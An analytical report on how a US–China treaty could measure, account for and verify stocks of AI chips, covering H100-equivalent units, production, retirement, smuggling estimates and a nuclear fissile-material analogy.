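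A treaty could also count chips by their memory. Capacity is how much data a chip's high-bandwidth memory can hold, and bandwidth is how fast the chip can read it. The H100 has 80 gigabytes and reads 3.35 terabytes per second, while the H200 has 141 gigabytes and reads 4.8 terabytes per second. Their peak arithmetic rates are about the same, so a treaty based on H100-equivalents would let a country swap all its H100s for H200s and gain over 40 percent more bandwidth with no increase in its counted total. McGuire considers bandwidth often more important than TPP for inference, because a chip answering questions spends much of its time reading data from memory. But a cap on memory alone would let states buy chips with more arithmetic for each gigabyte.

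Electrical power is the only one of these units that outsiders can estimate without entering a building. The estimate would cover more than the AI chips, however. Epoch AI finds that a whole data center draws roughly twice the chips' rated power, and inspectors would have to separate the AI chips' share from that of ordinary computers in the same building. Power is also a poor measure of compute because the work chips do per watt has improved by about 1.6 times a year, according to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*. At that rate, a country with a fixed power limit could reach ten times its original compute in five years by replacing its chips. The limit would also favor whichever side had the more advanced chip factories, currently the United States and its allies.

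### Two countries with the same total

ChinaTalk illustrates the weakness of a single total with two imaginary countries, Nvidiana and Huaweiopolis. Each owns 2 million H100-equivalents. Nvidiana has about 1.55 million chips, including around 300,000 of the newest models, closely connected in a few data centers. Huaweiopolis has about 7 million chips, but only 50,000 are the newest models, and those are scattered over several clusters. Nearly all the rest are older chips suited to inference, or general-purpose hardware. ChinaTalk concludes that only Nvidiana could train and serve the next generation of leading models.

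The numbers are only illustrative. ChinaTalk does not give the weights behind its totals, and if the newest chips count as 2.5 each, Nvidiana reaches 2 million only if every one of its older chips is as fast as an H100. A version with real specifications is easier to check. Suppose that Nvidiana owned nothing but B200s and Huaweiopolis nothing but 910Cs:

| Unit | Nvidiana (B200s) | Huaweiopolis (910Cs) | Who leads |
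|---|---|---|---|
| Number of chips | 0.88 million | 2.55 million | Huaweiopolis |
| H100-equivalents | 2 million | 2 million | Equal |
| Memory bandwidth (terabytes per second) | 7.0 million | 8.2 million | Huaweiopolis |
| Peak rate in each chip's fastest format (1 = an H100 at 8 bits) | 4 million | 2 million | Nvidiana |

The bandwidth row conflicts with ChinaTalk's argument that slow memory would leave much of Huaweiopolis's arithmetic unusable for inference. Each 910C has far less memory bandwidth than a B200, at 3.2 terabytes per second against 8. But Huaweiopolis needs almost three times as many chips to reach the same total arithmetic, so its fleet has slightly more bandwidth altogether.

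ChinaTalk's argument about networks is stronger. When a job is too large for one chip, the chips have to exchange data and wait for each other. Eight B200s can read a total of 64 terabytes per second from their own memory but can exchange only 14.4 with each other. A country with weaker chips must spread the same job over more of them, so it must use the slower connections more often. In training, late or uncoordinated updates can stop the model from improving.

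Better networking can partly make up for weaker chips. Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 joins 384 of its 910Cs, or about 300 H100-equivalents, into one system, while Nvidia's 72-chip Blackwell rack has about 180. Huawei's system uses more than five times as many chips, but it shows that a large group of weaker chips can work as a unit. McGuire objects that even under his most aggressive production assumptions, Huawei would make fewer than 5,000 of these systems by 2027.

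### Peak speed and useful speed

Peak rates overstate every chip's performance, since no chip is fully busy in real work. Scher and colleagues assume that a training run achieves half the H100's peak, and call even that optimistic. This distorts comparisons between countries because some chips fall further short of their peak than others. According to McGuire, researchers at the Chinese developer DeepSeek found that the 910C performs 60 percent as well as an H100, although its specifications imply about 80 percent. Elsewhere in the same article, he says the comparison was with the H200, so the result is only a rough guide. If the 60 percent figure held for all work, Huaweiopolis's 2.55 million chips would equal about 1.5 million H100s.

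Software and reliability account for some shortfalls. A program has to divide the work so that no part of the chip waits for another, and good programs for a new chip take time to write. McGuire adds that Ascend chips are known to be substantially less reliable than Nvidia's, though he gives no failure rate. Failures do more damage in a large training run, where one broken chip can hold up thousands of others. But software can improve after a treaty takes effect. If negotiators discounted the 910C by a quarter based on today's programs, better programs would raise Huaweiopolis's useful compute without adding to its declared total.

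A unit can also combine more than one specification. Epoch AI's Inference Performance Index, introduced in November 2026, combines a chip's arithmetic with its memory and its connections to other chips. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, the world's capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in a year by this index, while its 8-bit compute grew 2.6-fold. Agent capacity per H100-equivalent therefore rose about 1.8-fold. If that pace continued, two countries that replaced old chips with new ones while holding their H100-equivalents constant could still run many more agents each year.

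A combined index would close part of this gap, but someone has to decide how much weight each component gets, and the right weights for training differ from those for running agents. An index that suited today's agents could become outdated, and each side would argue for weights that gave its rival's chips a higher score.

Counting chips by measured speed would avoid that argument, but it would give countries a reason to make their chips perform badly in the official test, since slower chips would count for less. Peak arithmetic is harder to understate, because any chip that reaches a given rate in a test must be capable of at least that rate. That makes the H100-equivalent, or TPP, a reasonable main unit for a treaty despite its faults. A second limit on total memory bandwidth would catch the most obvious substitution, in which a state keeps its arithmetic constant and buys faster memory.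 The interwar naval treaties accepted a similar simplification when they counted warships by tonnage.

### Which chips count

No technical test separates AI chips cleanly from all others. Scher and colleagues define AI chips as circuits designed primarily for AI, plus any hardware that an owner could effectively repurpose for it. They also define a wider group of "advanced computer chips", which includes everything made with a manufacturing process of 28 nanometers or finer. That process is old enough that the group includes chips that control car engines. ChinaTalk estimates that a B200 is about 20,000 times as fast as such a chip. With the B200's lower dense rate, the ratio is nearer 10,000. Even then, 100,000 B200s would match about a billion engine-control chips, so a treaty can ignore these chips without much risk.

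US export rules restrict chips based on total processing performance (TPP), performance relative to the chip's size, and whether the maker markets the chip for data centers. The government has already had to revise these criteria. Nvidia responded to the first version, from 2022, with the A800 and H800, which it could legally sell to China. The government banned both in October 2023, and a few months later Nvidia began selling China the H20, which Institute for Progress analysts say was designed specifically to comply with the thresholds. The H20 has a TPP of 2,368, or about 0.15 H100-equivalents.

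A limit on total compute would weaken the incentive to design chips just below a performance threshold, since 6.5 million H20s would add about 1 million H100-equivalents to a country's total. But the incentive would return if the treaty excluded chips below a certain speed. That minimum would have to be low enough that nobody could assemble a useful stock from excluded chips.

Researchers who estimate compute stocks use looser rules. Epoch AI's *Machine learning hardware* includes a GPU or TPU if someone has trained a notable model on it or if a major cloud company rents it out for machine learning. It leaves out CPUs, which are general-purpose processors. Epoch AI's sales estimates also leave out gaming GPUs, as well as AI chips from Meta, Microsoft, Intel and several startups, which Epoch AI thinks make up less than 10 percent of the world's AI compute. These rules are adequate for describing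 the past, but a treaty would need to cover a new chip before anyone had trained a model on it, and it could not leave out a company because its sales were small.

Gaming GPUs are the hardest category to count. A government could pool large numbers of them for one job, as cryptocurrency miners have. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* predicts that whistleblowers or intelligence agencies would notice such an attempt. Including every gaming computer in a national total would require inspectors to intrude on millions of private owners. A sensible compromise would exempt gaming GPUs owned by individuals and count those that organizations install in large groups.

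Scher and colleagues apply their rules to groups of chips instead of individual types. Their draft would require monitoring for any cluster with more computing capacity or memory than 16 H100s. The memory limit, 1,280 gigabytes, is meant to stop people from dividing a forbidden training run among many small clusters. Chips belong to the same cluster if they are in one place, if links faster than 25 gigabits per second connect them, or if they work together on a job. Home internet connections are slower than that, so neighbors' gaming computers would not form a cluster by accident.

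The memory limit matters for newer chips. Ten H200s have only 10 H100-equivalents of arithmetic, but their 1,410 gigabytes of memory would exceed the limit. Seven B200s would fall just under both limits, but the usual eight-chip server would not.

The draft sets the limit at 16 H100s because few individuals own that many, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, and because such a cluster is slow. At half its peak speed, it would take about a week to perform 10²² operations, the level at which monitoring of training runs would begin, and two years to reach 10²⁴, the level above which they would be banned. Setting the limit much lower would be difficult, since clusters of fewer than 100 chips are expected to be hard to find, but the draft says it might have to fall to 8.

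This reasoning works for a rule about training runs, where the concern is whether any one owner can do something dangerous. But small holdings add up in a national total. Ten thousand exempt clusters of 16 H100s would contain 160,000 H100-equivalents, more than half the capacity of the Colossus 1 data center that Anthropic rents. A treaty on totals could still exempt small clusters from inspection but count them toward each country's total, using an estimate based on sales records. The estimate would be rough, but leaving these chips out would give both sides a reason to spread their chips among many small owners.

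## Existing chips, new production and retirement

Once two countries agree on a unit, they can keep a running account of each other's chips. For one country over one year, the account is:

Next year's stock = this year's stock + production + imports − exports − retirement − verified destruction

Suppose a country starts with 2 million H100-equivalents. During the year it makes 300,000 and imports 1 million. It also exports 100,000, retires 100,000, and destroys 500,000 in front of inspectors. It ends the year with 2.6 million. The country has destroyed a quarter of its original stock and still has 30 percent more compute than before.

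### Who holds the records

The companies that design and assemble chips know how many they make but rarely publish exact numbers, so outsiders estimate production from revenue. Epoch AI takes Nvidia's reported revenue from AI hardware, divides it among chip types using the company's comments to investors, and divides each share by an estimated price. The result depends heavily on that price. Epoch AI attributes about $126 billion to the Hopper generation, which includes the H100 and H200. At $30,000 a chip, that is 4.2 million chips, and at $25,000 it is 5 million. Nvidia's CEO, Jensen Huang, put the number at 4 million, excluding China. For the newer Blackwell chips, Epoch AI estimated 2.54 million by October 2025, about 15 percent below Huang's 3 million.

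Those errors are for the best-documented company in the industry. Epoch AI has no revenue model for Huawei, so it combines the estimates of outside analysts. In its sales table, it warns readers not to take the resulting margins of error too literally.

Inspectors with access to a company's books would not have to guess at prices, and could compare the number of finished chips with the parts used to make them. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) describes a public version of this check, which estimates how much advanced silicon, memory and packaging capacity the leading designers use.

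Customs records of imports and exports matter most for the United States, because TSMC makes most American-designed AI chips in Taiwan and they enter the American account as imports. Each shipment should appear in both the exporter's and the importer's records, so a mismatch is a warning. For example, Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of matching exports. Epoch AI considers the gap consistent with smuggling.

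Smuggled chips may be missing from both sets of records. Epoch AI finds that allegations of diverted or missing chips total almost 300,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, a quarter of what it estimates China legally imported or made for itself. Courts have not tested most of these allegations, and other smuggling may never have come to light, so the true figure could be higher or lower. Federal Reserve staff (2026) treat the available figures on AI clusters in China as a lower bound on the chips installed there.

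Retirement is the hardest part of the total to check from outside, since usually only the owner knows when it has unplugged a chip. No records of verified destruction exist yet, because inspectors would create them under a treaty.

### How long a cut lasts

Suppose a treaty reduces a stock and then places no limit on new chips. Let S be the stock before the cut, f the fraction that remains, and g the factor by which the stock grows each year. After t years the stock is f × S × gᵗ. It is back to S when gᵗ = 1/f, which gives:

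t = ln(1/f) ÷ ln(g)

Here ln is the natural logarithm. If the treaty halves the stock and the stock then grows 2.5-fold a year, t is 0.693 ÷ 0.916, or 0.76 years, so the stock returns to its original size in about nine months.

This formula assumes that new chips arrive in proportion to the chips that remain, so a country with half its former stock also gets half as many new ones. That would be roughly right if the treaty cut production by the same fraction. If the factories instead keep to their earlier plans, they add S × (gᵗ − 1) regardless of how many old chips the country destroyed. The stock then recovers when gᵗ = 2 − f, which is sooner:

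| Share of the stock destroyed | Recovery if new supply falls by the same share | Recovery if new supply is unchanged |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 3.8 months | 2.9 months |
| 50% | 9.1 months | 5.3 months |
| 75% | 18 months | 7.3 months |
| 90% | 30 months | 8.4 months |
| 100% | Never | 9.1 months |

The last row follows from the growth rate. A stock of compute that grows 2.5-fold a year doubles every nine months, so the country will add as much compute in the next nine months as it has accumulated so far. If it destroyed all its chips but its factories and suppliers carried on as planned, it could be back to its original stock nine months later.

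The actual growth rate is close to the one in the table. Epoch AI's 2.5-fold figure, down from about 6-fold in 2023, is for growth in the computing power added each quarter. But the world's total stock grew faster for a time, tripling in 2025 according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*.

Growth in the total stock slows toward 2.5-fold a year if yearly additions keep growing at that rate. If the stock at the end of 2024 counts as one unit, the tripling in 2025 added two units. The world then adds five units in 2026 and ends the year with eight, 2.7 times as many as the year before. The next year, the stock grows about 2.6-fold. At the 2.6-fold growth that Epoch AI found for the latest year, a halving lasts 8.7 months by the first formula and 5.1 months by the second.

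A cut in total compute would last longer if growth slowed. At 1.5-fold annual growth, compute would return to its earlier level 20 months after being halved if new supply also fell by half, and after a year if it did not. Epoch AI sees some signs that growth is slowing further, but they are not statistically significant and may only reflect the gap between Nvidia's Blackwell chips and their successor, Rubin.

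A cut also matters less as the stock grows. If a country halved its stock but its supply of new chips continued as planned, after two years it would have 5.75 times its original stock, 8 percent less than the 6.25 times it would have had without the cut. A treaty that destroyed chips without limiting new ones would delay a race by months.

### What the two sides add in a year

China's production is far behind America's. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million Ascend chips in 2026, while Nvidia makes 5.9 million. Because Nvidia's chips are also several times faster, the gap in compute is wider. In H100-equivalents, Huawei's output comes to 880,000 and Nvidia's to 23 million, so Huawei makes less than 4 percent as much compute. Even at the ends of Epoch AI's intervals that most favor Huawei, the share is only 6 percent. David Feith, in a piece for the Hudson Institute, cites Institute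 for Progress estimates that put Huawei at 1 to 2 percent of American output.

Epoch AI estimates that Broadcom, which arranges the manufacture of Google's TPUs, shipped TPUs equivalent to 2 million H100s in the third quarter of 2026. That is more than twice what Huawei will make in the whole year.

Huawei's output is low mainly because it is short of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which comes in stacks that sit beside the processor. Korean companies make much of the world's supply, and the United States restricted sales to China in December 2024. *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025) describes a rush to buy before the rules took effect. Samsung alone sent 7 million stacks to China in the month between the announcement and the deadline. In total, China obtained about 13 million stacks, enough for 1.6 million Ascend 910Cs at eight stacks each.

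Patel and colleagues predicted that China would run out of foreign HBM by the end of 2025. They expected CXMT, China's largest memory maker, to produce only about 2 million stacks in 2026, enough for 250,000 to 300,000 chips. They thought that without smuggling, Huawei would make fewer chips in 2026 than in 2025.

They were right about the shortage and apparently wrong about the number of chips. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will nearly double its output from about 800,000 in 2025, partly by using up what is left of the stockpile but mostly by designing a chip that does not need HBM:

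| Chip | Estimated output, 2026 | Source of memory |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | 750,000 | Slower memory, probably Chinese |
| Ascend 910C | 430,000 | Foreign HBM from the stockpile or smuggled in 2025 |
| Ascend 950DT | 240,000 | Chinese HBM |
| Ascend 950DT | 80,000 | Smuggled HBM |

Huawei's 950PR chip reads its memory at 1.6 terabytes per second, and its 950DT at 4 terabytes per second. Both have the same processor, so a treaty that measures compute in H100-equivalents would count each as about half an H100. Huawei intends the 950PR for the first stage of inference, in which the model processes the user's text, because that stage depends less on memory speed. Patel and colleagues had dismissed slower memory as unsuitable for leading models and large-scale inference.

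Huawei's HBM stockpile should be gone by the end of 2026. If Huawei then relied only on Chinese HBM, Epoch AI expects it to make about 1 million H100-equivalents in 2028, roughly 1 percent of Nvidia's output. As Chinese memory production grows, the ratio of Nvidia's usable HBM to Huawei's Chinese supply would fall from 73 in 2026 to 11 in 2028. But Nvidia's advantage in compute per gigabyte would grow from 2.7-fold to 9-fold. Multiplying the two gives a gap in compute of about 200-fold in 2026 and 100-fold in 2028. Even on optimistic assumptions about Chinese memory, Epoch AI roughly estimates that Huawei would make 12 million to 18 million H100-equivalents in 2030, less than a fifth of the number Epoch AI expects Nvidia to make in 2028.

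Imports could add to China's stock much faster than its own factories can. A forecast from early 2026 expected China to acquire about 320,000 B300-equivalents during the year, with a 90 percent interval from 150,000 to 600,000. The B300, a late Blackwell model, counts as 2.5 H100s, so the central estimate is about 800,000 H100-equivalents. Legally imported H200s would make up 60 percent of that total, Chinese-made Ascends 25 percent, and smuggled chips and Ascends made illegally in foreign factories the rest. The forecast left out chips that Chinese companies rent abroad.

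The forecast's largest item, Nvidia's H200, soon faced conflicting rules. Washington required that H200s sold to China stay there, while Beijing told its companies to use Nvidia chips only in their overseas operations, according to the newsletter AI Central. In April, US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick confirmed that Nvidia had earned nothing from H200 sales to China. The forecast also seems to have underestimated Huawei, since Epoch AI's figure for its output is at least three times what the forecast allowed for Ascend chips. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei could seize China's AI chip crown in 2026* (2026) cites a Financial Times report that Huawei expected its AI chip revenue to rise from $7.5 billion to $12 billion on orders for the 950PR. The forecast total may therefore turn out about right, but with a very different mix of chips.

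A change in US export policy could still reverse this. McGuire calculates that exporting 3 million H200s to China in 2026 would give the country more computing power than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029 at the earliest. Those exports would add over three times Huawei's annual output to China's stock.

### Stopping production without a cut

A treaty could stop chip production and leave existing chips alone. In the short run, this would keep the ratio of AI compute between the United States and China constant. Epoch AI estimates from customs and production data that 72 percent of the AI compute made since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China, so a halt would hold the ratio near seven to one. Cutting both countries' compute by an equal percentage would also leave the ratio unchanged.

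The country that is behind may refuse to halt production, as Salib expects of China, but continued production may leave it worse off. If production continues, the ratio of the two stocks moves toward the ratio of the yearly additions. Suppose one country has 7 million H100-equivalents and adds 12 million in a year, while the other has 1 million and adds 1 million. After a year they have 19 million and 2 million, so the ratio has risen from 7 to 9.5. A halt at the start of the year would have kept it at 7, which is better for the weaker country.

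If China's leaders share Epoch AI's view of Huawei, they should find a halt attractive. If they expect their memory makers to catch up, or Washington to relax its export controls, they should prefer to wait. They might also refuse, whatever the ratio, because a halt would stop China's young chip industry before it could do without foreign parts. If the treaty later collapsed, American suppliers would probably restart with better machines and more experience.

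A halt would also need to cover parts. Patel and colleagues report that Huawei obtained more than 2.9 million Ascend processor dies, the pieces of silicon that do the arithmetic, from TSMC in violation of export controls. They also report that by 2025 Chinese factories could make more dies than there was memory for. A country with a store of dies could agree to stop production, then assemble finished chips from those dies and smuggled memory. The accounts would therefore have to list dies and stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) as well as chips, much as nuclear inspectors account for material before it goes into a weapon.

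### Retirement and broken chips

Public estimates of compute stocks mostly add up past sales. This overstates the number of working chips, because some have failed and owners have scrapped or replaced others. Epoch AI thinks an Nvidia chip typically lasts between three and six years. Its sales database does not explicitly account for retirement, on the grounds that sales have grown so fast that old chips hardly matter.

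For now, old chips account for little of the total compute. If sales grow by a factor g each year, the share of all compute ever sold that is more than L years old is 1/gᴸ. At 2.5-fold growth, chips more than three years old make up 6 percent of the total, and those more than six years old make up 0.4 percent. Epoch AI's table for 2022 adds up to about 280,000 H100-equivalents. If owners had scrapped all of those chips by the end of 2025, the world's working stock of 12 million to 16 million H100-equivalents would have been about 2 percent smaller.

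The delay of one or two quarters between delivery and use causes a larger error. At 2.5-fold annual growth, it makes the working stock 20 to 37 percent smaller than cumulative deliveries.

Retirement would matter much more once a treaty had slowed production. If a country makes the same amount of compute every year for ten years and its chips last five, half of everything it has made will have been retired, and an estimate based on sales would be twice the true stock. Keeping a stock constant requires replacing a sixth to a third of it each year, depending on how long the chips last. In the sequence above, the world starts 2026 with three units and adds five during the year. Holding the total at three would take half a unit to one unit a year, so production would have to fall by 80 to 90 percent.

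A complete halt to chip production would reduce stocks slowly at first, because so many of the chips would be new. If stocks had grown 2.5-fold a year and every chip lasted exactly three years, a country would lose about 10 percent of its original compute in the first year after the halt, 26 percent in the second and the remaining 64 percent in the third. Real chips would fail at varying ages and would probably last longer than this, since owners often replace working chips with faster ones, which they could not do under a halt.

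A state could also cheat by reporting working chips as broken or retired. A country with 2 million H100-equivalents that reported 5 percent of them broken each year would remove 100,000 from its account annually, and it could keep running some of them elsewhere. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would therefore count a broken or retired chip as working until inspectors certify its destruction. The rule would cost an honest state little beyond storage, and every state would have a reason to get its scrap destroyed promptly because scrap would count toward its limit.

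Even a chip that is beyond repair can have valuable parts. Patel and colleagues report that after the United States restricted HBM sales, two Asian companies, CoAsia Electronics and Faraday, supplied China with non-functional chips that carried HBM. The group believes this trade stopped after it published its findings in 2025. Inspectors would have to make sure the memory is destroyed along with the processor.

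### The fissile material cut-off

Diplomats have argued for three decades over whether a limit on new production of nuclear weapons material should also cover existing stocks. In September 1993 President Bill Clinton proposed a treaty to end the production of plutonium and highly enriched uranium for nuclear weapons, and the UN General Assembly endorsed the idea that December. Diplomats called it the fissile material cut-off treaty, after materials that can sustain a nuclear chain reaction. It would have ended new production for weapons but let each state keep the material it already had.

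That suited the United States, Russia, Britain and France. They had large stocks from the Cold War and had stopped making more, or soon would, so the treaty would require little change from them. India also opposed including stocks. Pakistan, which had less material than India, objected that a ban on new production would make India's lead permanent. Egypt, Iran and several other states without nuclear weapons wanted stocks included because a treaty that left them out would do little for disarmament. Some of the states that wanted broader coverage dropped the word "cut-off" and spoke of a fissile material treaty.

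The talks were to take place in the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva, where any member can block a decision. In 1995 the Canadian diplomat Gerald Shannon found a compromise in which the negotiating mandate would mention only production, but his report said delegations could raise existing stocks during the talks. The conference set up a committee in August 1998. It met for a few weeks, and the conference did not renew it.

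Members agreed on a new program of work in 2009, but Pakistan blocked it. The year before, the countries that control nuclear exports had allowed India to buy uranium abroad for its civilian reactors. Pakistan argued that India could now save its own uranium for weapons, which would increase the advantage that a cut-off would lock in. By 2025 negotiations had still not resumed.

The United States and Russia did reduce stocks outside the conference. Under a 1993 agreement, Russia diluted 500 tonnes of weapons uranium into reactor fuel and sold it to the United States, finishing in 2013. The two countries could agree on this without a consensus that included Pakistan, and the United States and China could do the same with chips.

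Pakistan objects that a ban on producing fissile material would lock in India's larger stockpile. China could similarly object that a halt in chip production would lock in the US lead, but the objection is weaker for chips because they wear out. Plutonium-239 has a half-life of about 24,000 years, so a production ban alone would not reduce stockpiles in any useful time. A halt in chip production would shrink both countries' stocks within several years.

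Another difference is that the leading nuclear states were offering to give up production they no longer wanted. In a halt on chip production, the United States would give up far more new compute than China, and its companies still want that compute. In this case, the stronger objection to a cut-off might therefore come from the side that is ahead.

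## How large the American and Chinese stocks are

A treaty that halted production or cut both stocks by some percentage would start from what each country held when it took effect. Estimates for the end of 2025 imply that American companies owned about 16 million H100-equivalents. Estimates for China range from 1.2 million to 2.8 million, mainly because analysts disagree about what to include. Some count only chips that Chinese companies bought legally or got from Huawei. Others add smuggled chips, chips from smaller Chinese makers, and foreign chips that Chinese companies rent.

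### From Nvidia's revenue to each owner's chips

The most detailed public estimates come from Epoch AI. It first estimates how many chips each designer has sold, which for Nvidia means dividing revenue by estimated prices. It then divides those chips among their owners, as described in its *Methodology*.

For most of 2025, Nvidia told investors that about half of its data center revenue came from large cloud companies, which Epoch AI takes to mean Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Oracle. Nvidia does not publish a figure for each company, so Epoch AI relies on analysts' estimates. Bloomberg's analysts, for example, attributed 19 percent of Nvidia's total revenue to Microsoft. Epoch AI converts this to 21 percent of data center revenue by assuming that Microsoft bought only data center products, which brought in about 88 percent of Nvidia's total revenue in 2024.

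The biggest customers also pay 5 to 10 percent less per chip, so Epoch AI raises their chip counts by 3 to 6 percent. If Nvidia sold a million H100-equivalents outside China, Microsoft's share would be 210,000 before this adjustment and 216,000 to 223,000 after it.

Epoch AI compares these shares with the companies' other disclosures. Meta said in January 2024 that it planned to buy 340,000 Hopper chips that year, or 12.5 percent of the 2.7 million Epoch AI estimates Nvidia sold. Analysts had put Meta's share at about 11 percent. For 2025, Epoch AI raised Meta's share to 13 percent, because a constant share would have meant Meta was spending a shrinking part of its investment budget on Nvidia chips during an AI boom.

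The evidence on Oracle is thinner. A share of 7 to 8 percent implies that Oracle bought just over 500,000 H100-equivalents in the first nine months of 2025. About half would then have gone to its largest project, the Stargate campus in Abilene, Texas. Epoch AI finds that plausible, but a share of 6 or 10 percent would probably have looked plausible too.

For two companies, Epoch AI estimates chip counts from electrical power instead of revenue shares. CoreWeave, the largest of the newer cloud companies that specialize in AI, reported 53,000 GPUs on 70 megawatts at the end of 2023 and 250,000 on 360 megawatts a year later. The 197,000 GPUs it added needed 290 megawatts, or about 1,470 watts each, including the servers around them. In 2025 CoreWeave published only its power capacity, which grew by 490 megawatts. Epoch AI divides that growth by the power each type of chip needs and estimates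 that CoreWeave added about 247,000 GPUs.

Epoch AI estimates that CoreWeave had 520,000 GPUs, or 852,000 H100-equivalents, at the end of the year, including chips that were probably waiting for power. As a check, it calculated that CoreWeave's installed chips would have earned about $4.9 billion in 2025 at normal rental prices, which is close to the $5.1 billion CoreWeave reported. Epoch AI used the capacity of xAI's two large data centers in the same way and estimated 550,000 H100-equivalents.

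Epoch AI assigns every TPU to Google and every Trainium, Amazon's own AI chip, to Amazon. It assigns to China the chips that Nvidia and its competitor AMD designed to comply with export rules, some older Nvidia chips sold before the rules began in October 2022, and all of Huawei's Ascends, which assumes that Huawei sold everything it made. Chips count toward their owner's country wherever they are located, so an American company's data center in Malaysia counts as American even if a Chinese company rents it.

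By this method, chipmakers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, of which Epoch AI thinks perhaps 16 million were running. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 percent of the total, or about 14 million, up from 63 percent at the start of 2024. Google alone had about 5 million. Chinese companies had just over 5 percent, or 1.16 million according to The New York Times, as quoted in Chip Briefing's *Weekly* (2026). They had 244,000 at the beginning of 2024, so China's stock grew almost fivefold in two years, though its share of the world total fell.

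Epoch AI counted Oracle's Nvidia chips twice until mid-April, once as Oracle's and once among unidentified owners, according to its *Changelog* (2026). The mistake added about 1 million H100-equivalents to the world total, which was only 5 percent of the total but nearly as much as Chinese companies legally owned. Epoch AI published the 71 percent figure a day before the correction, so if the figure used the uncorrected total, the true share would be nearer 75 percent.

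Epoch AI's newer customs data count chips by location and put 72 percent of compute in the United States. This is close to the five companies' 71 percent share only by coincidence, because those companies also have data centers abroad and other owners have chips in the United States. China's share in the customs data is about 10 percent, twice its share in the ownership estimate, and smuggled chips could explain most of the difference.

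### Owners nobody has identified

Subtracting every owner that Epoch AI can name from the 20 million leaves a sizable remainder:

| Owner | H100-equivalents, end of 2025 | Share of world total |
|---|---|---|
| Five largest American companies | about 14.2 million | 71% |
| CoreWeave | 0.85 million | 4% |
| xAI | 0.55 million | 3% |
| Tesla | 0.12 million (as of September) | 1% |
| Chinese companies, official purchases and Huawei | 1.16 million | 6% |
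| Unidentified | about 3.1 million | 16% |

Epoch AI thinks that smaller cloud companies, of which there are at least dozens, probably own much of the remainder. Some of them work on what Nvidia calls "sovereign AI", projects that governments outside the United States promote to build up their own countries' capacity. Nvidia attributed 15 percent of its data center revenue to such projects in 2025 and named Canada, France, the Netherlands, Singapore and the United Kingdom as the main sources. American national laboratories and companies that run their own AI models also own some of the remaining chips.

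The unidentified chips matter to a treaty because smuggled chips probably came from this group. Epoch AI assumes that none of the chips it assigned to CoreWeave, xAI or the largest American companies ended up in China. By its median estimate of smuggling, about a fifth of the 3.1 million unidentified chips were in China by the end of 2025. The other 2.4 million or so could belong to American companies or to companies in third countries that might not join a treaty. Those remaining chips probably provide more compute than China had within its borders.

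### How much smugglers moved

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) gives a median estimate of 660,000 H100-equivalents smuggled into China by the end of 2025, with a 90 percent interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million. At the top of that range, more than half of the compute in China would have been smuggled. Epoch AI estimated the total in two ways, one starting from chips that disappeared from legitimate sales channels and the other from sellers who offer banned chips inside China.

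Epoch AI listed alleged cases of chip diversion in 2024 and 2025 from indictments and news reports, leaving out attempts known to have failed. The listed cases total about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100-equivalents, and two of them account for almost 90 percent of that compute. In one, US prosecutors accuse employees of Supermicro, an American server maker, of diverting $2.5 billion of Nvidia servers to a front company that sent most of them on to China. In the other, Bloomberg reported that Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company, had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia GPUs, while Nvidia had catalogued only about 86,000 at its sites. Epoch AI allows that only half of the Supermicro servers, and none of the missing Megaspeed chips, may have reached China.

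Epoch AI then divided the amount in the known cases by the share of all smuggling that it thinks investigators have discovered. For example, if 150,000 H100-equivalents from the known cases reached China, the total would be 1.5 million at a discovery rate of 10 percent, 600,000 at 25 percent, and less than 190,000 at 80 percent.

The central guess that investigators detect a quarter of smuggled chips is based on research about other crimes. They detect about 25 percent of tax evasion and 33 percent of corporate fraud. Epoch AI expects them to do better with chips than with some other contraband, because catching a repeat offender often exposes earlier shipments. The interval is so wide mainly because nobody has measured the detection rate for chips. The median from this method is 530,000.

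Epoch AI multiplied the number of sellers inside China by the number of chips each one handles. Reporters from The Wall Street Journal and The New York Times found between 70 and 100 sellers in 2024. Epoch AI assumed 38 to 150 for that year and a wider range for 2025, with each seller handling 204 to 12,000 chips a year. It then raised the result because some buyers probably arrange their own smuggling. The median is 700,000, with an interval of 230,000 to 2.3 million. The interval is wide because the highest assumed volume per seller is almost 60 times the lowest.

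The final estimate is a weighted average of the two methods, with more weight on the missing chips. Its interval is narrower than either method's own, which would be justified if the errors in the two calculations were unrelated. But Epoch AI acknowledges that some of the same chips probably appear in both, so the real uncertainty may be somewhat wider than the published interval.

ChinaTalk estimates that 452,000 H100-equivalents were smuggled over the same two years. It assumes fewer chips than Epoch AI does (378,000 against 466,000), and fewer of the newer, faster Blackwells among them. The two estimates are not independent, because both draw on a study of smuggling in 2024 by Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist for the Center for a New American Security. Both also depend heavily on a few cases. ChinaTalk raised its figure for 2025 from 240,000 to 312,000 after the Supermicro indictment.

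Trade records offer a partial check that doesn't depend on prosecutors or journalists. Chinese and Malaysian records of their server trade differ by $3.2 billion. At the value per unit of compute in the Supermicro case, that gap would be about 180,000 H100-equivalents through Malaysia alone, or a quarter of Epoch AI's median estimate. Some of those servers may belong to the known cases.

### Three counts of China's compute

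ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* adds up the supply from every source and reaches 2.8 million H100-equivalents for China, more than twice the 1.16 million in Epoch AI's ownership data. Its figures for legal imports and Huawei, which come largely from Epoch AI, add up to exactly 1.16 million. The rest of its total comes from sources that the ownership figure leaves out.

CSIS forecast that China would have 4.6 million AI accelerators at the end of 2025, against 14.3 million for the United States, counting chips without adjusting for speed. The Chinese total includes 1.9 million H20s and similar chips, each with about 15 percent of the arithmetic speed of an H100. The American figure happens to be almost the same as the 14.2 million H100-equivalents that the five largest companies owned, but H100-equivalents are adjusted for speed.

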